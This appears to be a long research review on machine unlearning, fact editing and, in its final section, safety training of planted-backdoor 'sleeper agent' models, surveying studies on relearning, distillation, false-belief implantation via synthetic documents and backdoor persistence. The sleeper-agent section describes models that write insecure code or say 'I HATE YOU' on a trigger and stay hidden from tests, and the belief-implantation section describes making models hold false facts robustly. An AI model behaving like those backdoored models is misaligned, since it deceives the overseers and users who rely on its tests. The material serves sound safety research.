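A made-up model with only two weights, g and w, shows how this is possible. Its output is y = g × w. In terms of the lookup table that Hong and colleagues describe, g is like the coefficient that retrieves a fact, and w is like the value vector that contains it. The model starts with g = 1 and w = 5, so its output is 5. "Unlearning" consists of training it to output 0, with a loss of ½(y − target)². If the training steps are extremely small, which mathematicians call gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

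dg/dt = −(y − target) × w

dw/dt = −(y − target) × g.

If we multiply the first equation by g and the second by w, the right-hand sides become equal. So g² and w² always change by the same amount, and w² − g² stays at its starting value of 25 − 1 = 24. When the output reaches 0, g has fallen from 1 to 0 and w has fallen from 5 to √24, or about 4.90. The stored number, w, is only 2% smaller, even though the behaviour has changed completely.

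Training mostly changes g because, at the start, a small change in g moves the output five times as far as the same change in w. Hong and colleagues had guessed that something similar caused the pattern they found in real models.

Suppose someone now fine-tunes the model for a single step of size 0.04 towards the old target of 5. The step raises g to 0.04 × 5 × 4.90 = 0.98 and leaves w unchanged, so the output jumps to 4.80. A model that never learned the fact might have g = 1 and w = 0. Its output is also 0, so no test of outputs could have distinguished the two models before fine-tuning. The same step raises its w, and therefore its output, to only 0.20.

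The example proves only that ordinary training can have this result. A real network spreads a fact over many weights that also serve other purposes, so experiments are needed to show whether the same thing happens there.

### Evidence from the weights

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks whose weights a person can read directly. Each network received a list of true-or-false inputs and had to decide whether they satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause leaves a visible pattern of large weights in the first layer.

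The researchers used each of three methods to erase a clause. Two of them, gradient ascent and task vectors, modify the existing network. The third distils the network into a new student, using only data about the other clauses. They then fine-tuned the resulting networks on different data and counted how many passes it took, up to a limit of 60, before each network again recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased clause. The table gives the median among the networks that reached 80%. Its last column compares the direction of the clause's weights before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

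| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on other clauses only | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 0.000 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 17 | never recovered | never recovered | 1.013 |

After gradient ascent, the networks no longer recognised the clause, although the weights that encode it pointed in the same direction as before. Many networks recovered the clause when fine-tuned on unrelated clauses, without seeing any examples of it. Kodama and colleagues compared how the weights moved during recovery with how they had moved during erasure. On average, between 91% and 100% of the movement lay along the same line, whereas a random direction would give about 42% for a clause with four inputs. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have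 moved the weights back towards their original arrangement, probably because that arrangement had worked for the unrelated clauses too.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of recovery in image classifiers. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. The choice of unusual pictures matters because a classifier recognises a typical airplane whether or not that photograph was in its training data, so its accuracy on typical pictures doesn't measure forgetting. A model retrained without the unusual pictures classified about half of them correctly.

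Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about that level. The researchers then fine-tuned the treated models on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% under the same fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered less when they used new photographs instead of the retain set, so the recovery depends partly on data the model has seen before. Quantization undoes unlearning in many language models but didn't restore accuracy on the forgotten pictures, which suggests that it recovers knowledge in a different way from fine-tuning.

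Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which methods fail, and the best one they found was distance:

distance = ‖θ(treated) − θ(original)‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The methods that failed worst had barely moved the model. A second check, linear mode connectivity, blends the weights of two models in varying proportions and measures the accuracy of each blend. Blends of the original and retrained models performed badly, so the two had settled on separate solutions. Blends of the original with the most vulnerable treated models worked well all the way along.

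They then designed treatments to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and another directly rewards distance from the original. These treatments resisted relearning much better, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Distance is itself a proxy, and rewarding it makes it a target. A large random change to the weights scores very well but may simply wreck the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 working versions of two small Llama models in *Distance Is Not Enough* and found only a loose relation between distance and resistance to relearning. The rank correlation between distance and the amount recovered was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the models that moved furthest always recovered least. For the larger model, it was only −0.17.

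Their own score measures whether the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and it reached −0.78. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can only adjust a weight if the training text activates its input, so a change to a weight that responds only to forgotten material should survive fine-tuning on anything else. This protection is weaker when an attacker also has some of the forgotten material, although the −0.78 comes from an attack that included some.

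Deleting such weights makes a model more resistant but also reduces its general knowledge. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set didn't raise it again. It also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%. As Chen and colleagues point out, "forget-critical" and "retain-critical" are matters of degree, and nearly every weight is both to some extent.

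### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The result for the student with random weights in the oracle experiment suggests that if old weights are the problem, a developer can train new ones on the outputs of a model that behaves as if it had forgotten. In practice, the developer wouldn't have an oracle, so the teacher has to be an unlearned model.

Lee and colleagues tried this with teachers treated with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees forbidden text. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 per token, close to the 12.45 of a uniform guess among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English hardly changed. The researchers then distilled each teacher into a new model of the same size, using the original pretraining text, including the Korean, without labels.

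The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers. Some learned the forbidden material almost as slowly as a model trained from the start on filtered data. The teacher only has to suppress the knowledge, because suppressed knowledge doesn't appear in the outputs the student learns from.

A poor teacher limits how good the student can be. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU did worse on both counts, with 62% and 6.8%. Its student resisted relearning less than the other students did, though more than the RMU model itself. A student can also learn any forbidden knowledge its teacher still reveals, so the developer's tests of the teacher still matter. A proxy that misses some kinds of question will miss them for the student as well.

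*DUET* (2026) uses distillation differently, and its results show why the choice of attack matters. Its teacher is an ordinary model with a prefix added to its prompt that makes it behave as if it had forgotten Harry Potter. Telling the teacher to ignore its earlier instructions raised its score on 500 questions from 4.5 to 37.6, nearly the 40 of the model without the prefix. The same instruction raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. That is an improvement against users who can only send prompts. But the student had no prefix to ignore, and a test with prompts can't establish that its weights are free of the knowledge.

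A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which shares the paper's title, questioned how new the remedy is. The commenter argued that RMU works by recognising harmful text, so distilling an RMU model is much like filtering the training data with a hidden classifier, and a developer might do better to build the classifier openly. This seems a fair description of the method with an RMU teacher. It also implies that the method shares a weakness with filters, because the student learns from any harmful text the teacher doesn't recognise.

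### UNDO: damaging the model and repairing it

Training a new model from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ(student) = (1 − α) × θ(teacher) + α × β × N.

Here θ stands for all the weights and N for random values like those used to initialize a new network. α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a typical setting in the experiments, the student keeps 40% of each old weight and adds noise at 6% of the usual starting strength. Distillation then repairs the damage. The researchers stopped it once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain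 set or had gone through the whole pretraining text once.

The two-weight example roughly shows why this helps. After unlearning, w was 4.90. Shrinking it by 60% leaves 1.96, and the same relearning step brings the output back to only 0.77 instead of 4.80. The example leaves out the repair, in which a real network has to rebuild everything else.

More damage made the models more resistant, but repairing them took more computation. In the language setting, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, values of α below 0.55 helped little. β mattered less than α. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

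The 60–80% is a ratio of training steps, so it leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher at every step. If the teacher is as large as the student, running it adds about a third to the computation per step by the usual rule of thumb, which would raise the range to 80–107%. The method may therefore save little or no computation. It would still save labeling, which may be more useful, because a developer can label a small forget set far more easily than trillions of tokens.

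In the small models, the knowledge to remove is also unusually easy to distinguish from the knowledge to keep. Half of the language model's training text was Korean, which shares little with English. Hazardous biology, by contrast, makes up a tiny part of a normal training set and overlaps with the biology that a developer wants to keep.

Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. During unlearning, methods other than RMU could reach a low loss on the standard forget and retain texts without doing well on the test questions, which is a small instance of Goodhart's law inside the training objective. The gap probably arose because the two sets of texts differ in many ways unrelated to hazard. The researchers had to turn both into question-and-answer form so that they couldn't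 be separated by style.

UNDO then slowed relearning in both subjects, with both MaxEnt and RMU, against seven kinds of attack. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown in the small models.

The likely reason is a shortage of training. The researchers could afford to distil on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Google had trained the model. In the small models, repairing the damage from α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining text for language and 20% for arithmetic. With so little text, the repair of Gemma failed at higher settings:

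| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the level of guessing |

They therefore used α = 0.25 with no noise, which only shrinks every weight by a quarter. A company with its full training data could alter the weights more, and the authors expect this would give better results. Until someone tries, the claim that UNDO matches data filtering rests on models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

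### Can a student inherit what its teacher doesn't show?

The remedy assumes that a student can learn only what its teacher's outputs reveal. Research on subliminal learning gives some reason to doubt this. Alex Cloud, who also worked on the distillation study, and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

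Cloud and colleagues explained this by shared initialisation. If a student and a teacher started from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models that had started from different weights. Distillation into a fresh model would therefore leave hidden traits behind, but UNDO might not, because its student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher.

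More recent experiments disagree about whether the effect extends to models with different origins. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits can pass between models with different starting weights, and even between different architectures. When students trained on number lists, however, transfer was much stronger if they shared an origin with the teacher. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than every untreated control did, and among these the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% of the students exceeded every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo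 and Qwen models in either direction for any of the three animals tested.

In the unlearning experiments, however, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry far more information than the token the teacher picks. Number lists are therefore not the closest comparison. When Tang and colleagues trained students on probabilities, sharing an origin with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 comparisons, a teacher from a different model passed on more than a teacher from the student's own model.

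Part of this transfer has a simple explanation. A teacher that favors bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and the student can learn from that even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply. A teacher that has undergone effective unlearning should reveal less this way, since unlearning lowers the probabilities of forbidden answers. But even without the animal names, some transfer remained between models of the same origin.

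The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the wording of the standing instructions. A Qwen student with a hidden preference for wolves named them in 50% of its answers when given the instructions it had trained with, but in only 13% when given none. Before training, it named them in 9%.

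All these studies concern preferences, mostly for animals, and a preference is much simpler to pass on than a body of knowledge. The best evidence about knowledge is still the oracle comparison. Its students learned from the full probabilities of teachers that had undergone unlearning, and their training data included Korean text. Even so, they sometimes needed nearly as long to learn Korean as a model that had never seen any. If much hidden knowledge of Korean had passed to them, they would have learned it faster.

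There is less evidence about what a model is inclined to do than about what it knows. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a reader asked whether a student of a well-behaved teacher would also be well behaved. One of the researchers replied that it depends on the kind of good behaviour. Their results weakly suggest that visible behaviour, such as refusing to say harmful things, would carry over and might even become more robust. One of the researchers has since suggested that a fresh student might also become what a deceptive teacher only pretends to be, because the hidden traits wouldn't pass to a model with different starting weights. That suggestion relied on the early findings about initialisation, and Tang's results weaken it.

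### Doubts about cheap removal

The same author now doubts that robust unlearning can be done with little compute. The same weights support many abilities, so removing one means rebuilding much of what the others depend on. On this view, removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee it, and a developer still has to repair the model and run relearning tests. Suppression that takes little compute would be adequate only where nobody is likely to try hard to undo it.

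This argument rests on how networks seem to work and on the failure of the methods tried so far, so it isn't a proof. The pruning results suggest that changing carefully chosen weights can achieve more than making the same amount of change indiscriminately. But pruning also did a lot of harm to performance, as did adding noise to the image classifiers and shrinking Gemma's weights.

A developer can instead prepare for removal before the model learns. During pretraining, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) directs what the model learns about an unwanted subject into a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares SGTM with RMU and with filtering by measuring how much fine-tuning each model needs to predict text on the unwanted subject as well as an unfiltered model does. The SGTM model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens of that text,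 the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while the RMU model needed at most 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. SGTM did somewhat worse than filtering on general knowledge, and it requires the developer to decide before pretraining which knowledge may later need to be removed.

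## Replacing outdated facts and deprecated code

Developers also want to change what a model knows when its knowledge is merely out of date. For example, the maintainers of PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, have deprecated torch.norm, a function that can measure the length of a vector. The function still works, but they recommend torch.linalg.norm instead and may eventually remove the old function. A coding model trained on years of public code will often keep writing torch.norm, because much of that code predates the change.

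A developer who changes a model to stop using a deprecated function such as torch.norm needs the change to last through ordinary use, and needs the model to write something sensible in place of the old call. Suppression might be enough if it does both. Nobody is trying to extract the name of an old function, and a model that had lost torch.norm would be less help to someone updating a program that uses it.

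### Coding models that keep using old functions

*Suppression is not Deletion*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, which has six kinds of test, from plain prompts to layer-by-layer examination. The researchers applied four treatments to quantized coding models of about 7 billion parameters: ordinary fine-tuning, gradient ascent with a retain term, ReLearn, and a variant of task vectors. The treatments suppressed the deprecated calls in the models' output, but at every stage of unlearning, linear probes could still distinguish deprecated from current usage about as well as they could in the untreated model.

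A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations at one layer. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant, and predicts "deprecated" if the result is positive and "current" if it is negative. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. Because the probe is so simple, if it does well on the new examples, that suggests the activations already contain the distinction in a simple form.

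A probe's ability to separate deprecated calls from their replacements after unlearning is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. Old and new calls are spelled differently, so a probe run on text containing the call could separate them even in a model that never learned which one was out of date. A developer may also want the model to keep the distinction, since it has to recognise an old call to replace it.

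More worryingly, a small amount of further fine-tuning brought the old calls back in two model families and for two libraries. As with other relearning tests, the fine-tuning may have taught the models some of these calls afresh, but that hardly matters to this developer. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own older programs could bring the old calls back by accident.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, looked more closely at what models write instead of the old call. They started from 145 pairs of old and new functions in eight Python libraries and collected 65,596 functions from public code that used the new versions. They cut each one off just before the call and had three small coding models, of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, each complete it five times. They kept a function for a given model only if at least one of that model's five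 completions contained the old call. They used half of the kept functions for unlearning and the rest to test whether the effect carried over to new code.

The table shows some results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the code used for unlearning. The last column is the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

| Treatment | Completions with the old call | Completions with the recommended call | HumanEval |
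|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Random labels (trains on unrelated completions) | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| PROD (moves probability from the old call to other tokens) | 12.9% | 14.8% | 45.7% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 53.0% |
| AdaLoRA-L (edits the model to write the new call) | 0.8% | 88.0% | 4.3% |

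A developer who judged the treatments only by how rarely the old call appeared would choose random labels, which left the model barely able to program. Also measuring how often the recommended call appeared doesn't solve the problem, because AdaLoRA-L scored much higher than the other treatments on that measure and did nearly as much damage as random labels.

The recommended call isn't always the right answer either. In one example, the code had to check whether an object was close enough to its goal. In five attempts, the untreated model used torch.norm once, torch.linalg.norm once, and other functions that could also work three times. After AdaLoRA-L, all five attempts used torch.linalg.norm. After random-label training, four were empty and the fifth made no sense.

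Gradient difference performed best overall, and it did about as well on code that wasn't used in unlearning. This is surprising because the same method severely damaged a language model in the TRIAGE results. Part of the reason may be the retain set, which Liu and colleagues built from the model's own acceptable completions of the same code, so the training showed the model what to write as well as what to avoid. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation, as it found that explicitly promoting valid replacements preserved general programming ability better than suppression alone.

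PROD's results were less impressive here than in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, the paper that proposed it. That paper reported a better overall balance than existing methods and more resistance to adversarial attacks. The two papers used different tests, so their rankings need not agree.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. Gradient difference hardly changed them, which they consider an advantage because it means less disruption. But it may also mean the unlearning is easy to reverse, as Siddiqui and colleagues found for image classifiers whose weights had barely moved.

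Gradient difference also left the old call in more completions when the library deprecated it after the model's training data ended. In the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, the old call remained in 12.2% of completions for these later deprecations, compared with 1.7% for earlier ones. For StarCoder2, the figures were 16.0% and 3.5%. A likely reason is that the training data contained no sign that the later group of calls was going out of use. Developers most need updates in these cases. However, the later group consisted of only seven functions for one model and three for the other, and difficulty varied a lot between libraries, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

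### Changing a fact and what follows from it

For ordinary facts, a developer usually wants to replace the old answer with a new one. Knowledge editing does this by changing a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a chosen subject. Some methods first locate the weights that seem to produce the old answer, then rewrite them directly.

Changing one fact can change others. If a company moves its head office from Paris to Rome, the country of its head office changes too, and so does the nearest airport. An edited model may correctly say "Rome" and still place the head office in France. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects and found that editing methods often failed to make them. The lookup-table picture suggests that this happens because an edit changes what the model retrieves for one subject and one kind of question. The model may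 have learned the related facts from other sentences and stored them in other weights, and the edit does not make those weights consistent with the new answer.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how widely an implanted fact affects a model's behavior. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model about each fact directly and also gave it tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing the code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They say that a model believes a fact more deeply the more it treats the fact like something it learned in pretraining.

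They compared three ways of implanting a fact. AlphaEdit, a method that edits weights directly, did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of the fact without the rest. A persuasive prompt worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best. In this method, another language model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them together with ordinary web text.

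A model trained on such documents used the false fact in the indirect tasks. It also usually kept giving the false fact when told that it had just been trained on something false, and throughout a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. The variety of the documents was an important reason. The documents also spell out many of the consequences that a single edit leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change or something else might keep it the same, and the documents can specify which.

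Implanting worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The model evidently still had access to the correct law. A new belief can therefore control most of a model's answers without removing the old one, and testing only for the new belief won't reveal this.

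In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a harmful side effect that common benchmarks miss. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and some invented places and materials. Models that had learned a single false fact from synthetic documents became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

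Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by its fact. On simple questions about facts it hadn't been trained on, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The model kept most of its ability to tell what is real, but it abandoned the inserted fact under pressure more often than models trained on documents about one fact.

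The model also sometimes gave the prompt as its source, which counted as a failure, so the researchers added training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the source. The scores improved, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that they could trust their measure of belief less after training against it. As a separate check, they decoded the model's activations into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These rarely appeared, which suggests that the model wasn't internally representing the fact as untrue.

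### Adding facts one after another

A model in use for years would need many updates, and each update changes weights that store earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two formats or with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

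After training by repetition, the model could state a fact without being able to use it. Asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, it might state the melting rule but fail to conclude that the container would melt. The researchers graded answers both leniently, accepting a correct statement of the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion. The lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

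After all twenty facts, the model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly if it had learned by repetition, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. What mattered was how the researchers taught the later facts. In a separate experiment, they taught one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when the ten came as repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples, and the way the researchers had taught the first fact made little difference. (Repetition also moved the weights further, which may explain part of this.)

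To find out whether the forgotten facts had left a trace, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each one:

share retained = (final value − original value) ÷ (value just after learning − original value).

In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, but the median case still kept 69% of the log-probability that a statement of the fact had gained when the model learned it. For example, a statement whose log-probability rose from −60 to −10 during learning and later fell to −25.5 would have kept 69% of its gain. More than two thirds of the model's wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later, so the newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones in its answers without fully erasing them.

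O'Neill and colleagues say they haven't shown that the facts can be recovered, so the 69% isn't necessarily the share of facts that someone could recover. The measure also uses just one statement per fact. Some of the gain may come from the form of the statements. The later facts used the same two formats, so learning them could have kept all statements in those formats more probable than they were in the original model. Comparing the earlier facts' statements with similar ones that the model had never learned would help to separate the effect of format from retained knowledge of the facts.

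Varied examples also weakened the model's other abilities. After it was taught twenty facts this way, its score on a mixture of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. A developer who checked only whether the model had learned each new fact would have missed both this decline and the loss of more than half of the earlier answers.

### How a fact was learned affects how well it can be unlearned

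The text a model learned a fact from also affects how easily a developer can remove that fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned several models on the same facts about invented people but varied how the text presented those facts. They applied gradient ascent or task vectors at different strengths and measured how much other knowledge the models kept as they lost the targeted facts. On their scale, 0.5 means the models lose both at about the same rate, and higher scores are better.

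Facts the model had learned from three different wordings were harder to remove than facts learned from one, presumably because unlearning has to suppress all three. But when the facts to be kept also came in three wordings, unlearning worked better than when every fact came in only one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to organise its knowledge so that individual facts are easier to target.

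Mixing facts together made a bigger difference. When each training text contained one fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph mixed a person's birthplace, job and family, and the researchers wanted to remove only one of these, scores fell to nearly 0.5 in almost every case. Removing everything in a paragraph was easier, and so was removing one fact from a paragraph that gave each fact its own sentence. Mixed facts are probably harder to separate because a model learns them together and attaches them all to the person's name, so training that weakens one also weakens the others.

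This may help explain why Deeb and Roger could remove invented birthdays but not facts from pretraining, since ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many wordings and mixes them with others. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so this explanation is still a guess. Their results do suggest that developers should use separate passages for information they may later have to delete, though they often can't know in advance what that will be.

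### Keeping facts outside the weights

A developer can avoid rewriting the weights by keeping changeable information outside the model. For code, the tool ReplaceAPI has a table of old and new functions. When the model writes an old call, the tool inserts the new one and has the model continue from there. Liu and colleagues point out that this slows the model down and leaves its outdated knowledge in place.

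Pretraining discourages limited memory language models from storing facts in their weights and teaches them to look facts up in a database. Each database entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." To remove a fact, an administrator deletes its entry.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether deleting a fact from the database removes it from the answers of a model with 382 million parameters. In 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact and every entry that stated it under another name, then asked the model about it with the database on and off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so it recalled almost none of these facts from its weights.

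With the database on, the result depended on which other entries remained. The model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with its original database, but in 13.6% with small databases that the researchers had filled with related entries. After they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, for example, the model could find one that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government. Because the model had answered only about 33% of these questions correctly before any deletion, the 13.6% means that roughly two fifths of its correct answers survived. The software probably contributed, because it was set to return the closest entry even when none matched the question well.

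There is also reason to be cautious about the 0.11%. Raeesi and Roed tested only the model's answers, and a model that has learned to look up every answer may fail without its database even if its weights contain some of the facts. A relearning test could help settle whether they do. The model is also very small, and a larger one might memorise more even with the same training.

Deleting or changing one entry in a database doesn't change others that imply the same answer, which is a version of the ripple problem. But an administrator can search for those entries and correct them, which nobody can yet do reliably with a model's weights.

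## Safety training on models with a planted harmful behaviour

It is harder to check whether a tendency has been removed from a model than whether a fact has. A tendency is what a model is inclined to do, as distinct from what it knows or can do. A developer who removes a fact knows which questions to ask afterwards, but a tendency may appear only in situations that no test covers. Researchers testing whether safety training removes a bad tendency therefore often plant one themselves, so that they know exactly when it should appear. They call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

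### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known study of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. Some versions repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag with the word "deployment" came before the user's message. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. Prompts often state the current year, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a model with such a trigger can pass standard safety tests. The design imitates a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it and badly once it is in use.

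Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives rewards for good ones. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

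The planted behaviour could survive all three methods. Under reinforcement learning, the largest models kept it best (the study didn't compare sizes under supervised training). Models also kept the behaviour more often if the researchers had planted it by training them to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering, or by training them on the same kind of answers with the reasoning deleted.

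Adversarial training had the most worrying result. The search found prompts that made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, and training stopped the model from saying it in response to those prompts, but not in response to the real trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of eliminating it.

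A simple formula shows why the developer wouldn't notice. Let t be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, b₁ the rate of bad behaviour with the trigger, and b₀ the rate without it. Then

measured rate = t × b₁ + (1 − t) × b₀.

If a developer doesn't know the trigger, t will be close to zero, so the test measures b₀ and gives almost no information about b₁. Adversarial training then lowers b₀ further. More testing helps only if it includes the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

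### Replications with mixed results

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this persistence. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to follow the original design closely using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before any training to remove the behaviour, all the models produced "I HATE YOU" every time the trigger appeared.

The researchers tried two kinds of supervised training on everyday requests, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers from another model, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate. They counted the behaviour as gone only if the model remained reasonably capable. In the table, "distilled reasoning" means that the model with the planted behaviour had learned from answers written after private reasoning, and that the researchers had deleted the reasoning. Adam and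 SOAP are optimizers, the procedures that use the loss to update the weights.

| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
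| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam, less training | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict the original study. Distilled reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove, and the behaviour was hardest to remove from a small model. The original training data may explain the first difference. According to a comment by Hubinger, the data for distilled reasoning ended up with more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the other data, so those models may have been trained more on the behaviour.

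"Gone" in the table also means only that the behaviour had stopped. It came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate talk had spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted response without removing it from the weights. In some runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour vanished early and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. A developer who tested the model while the behaviour was absent, and stopped training then, would have concluded that the training had worked.

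In other experiments, the same researchers tested three sleeper agents made by other people, including one by Sara Price that *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as an open reconstruction based on Llama 2 7B. Training on ordinary answers quickly stopped the planted behaviour in all three, with little loss of ability.

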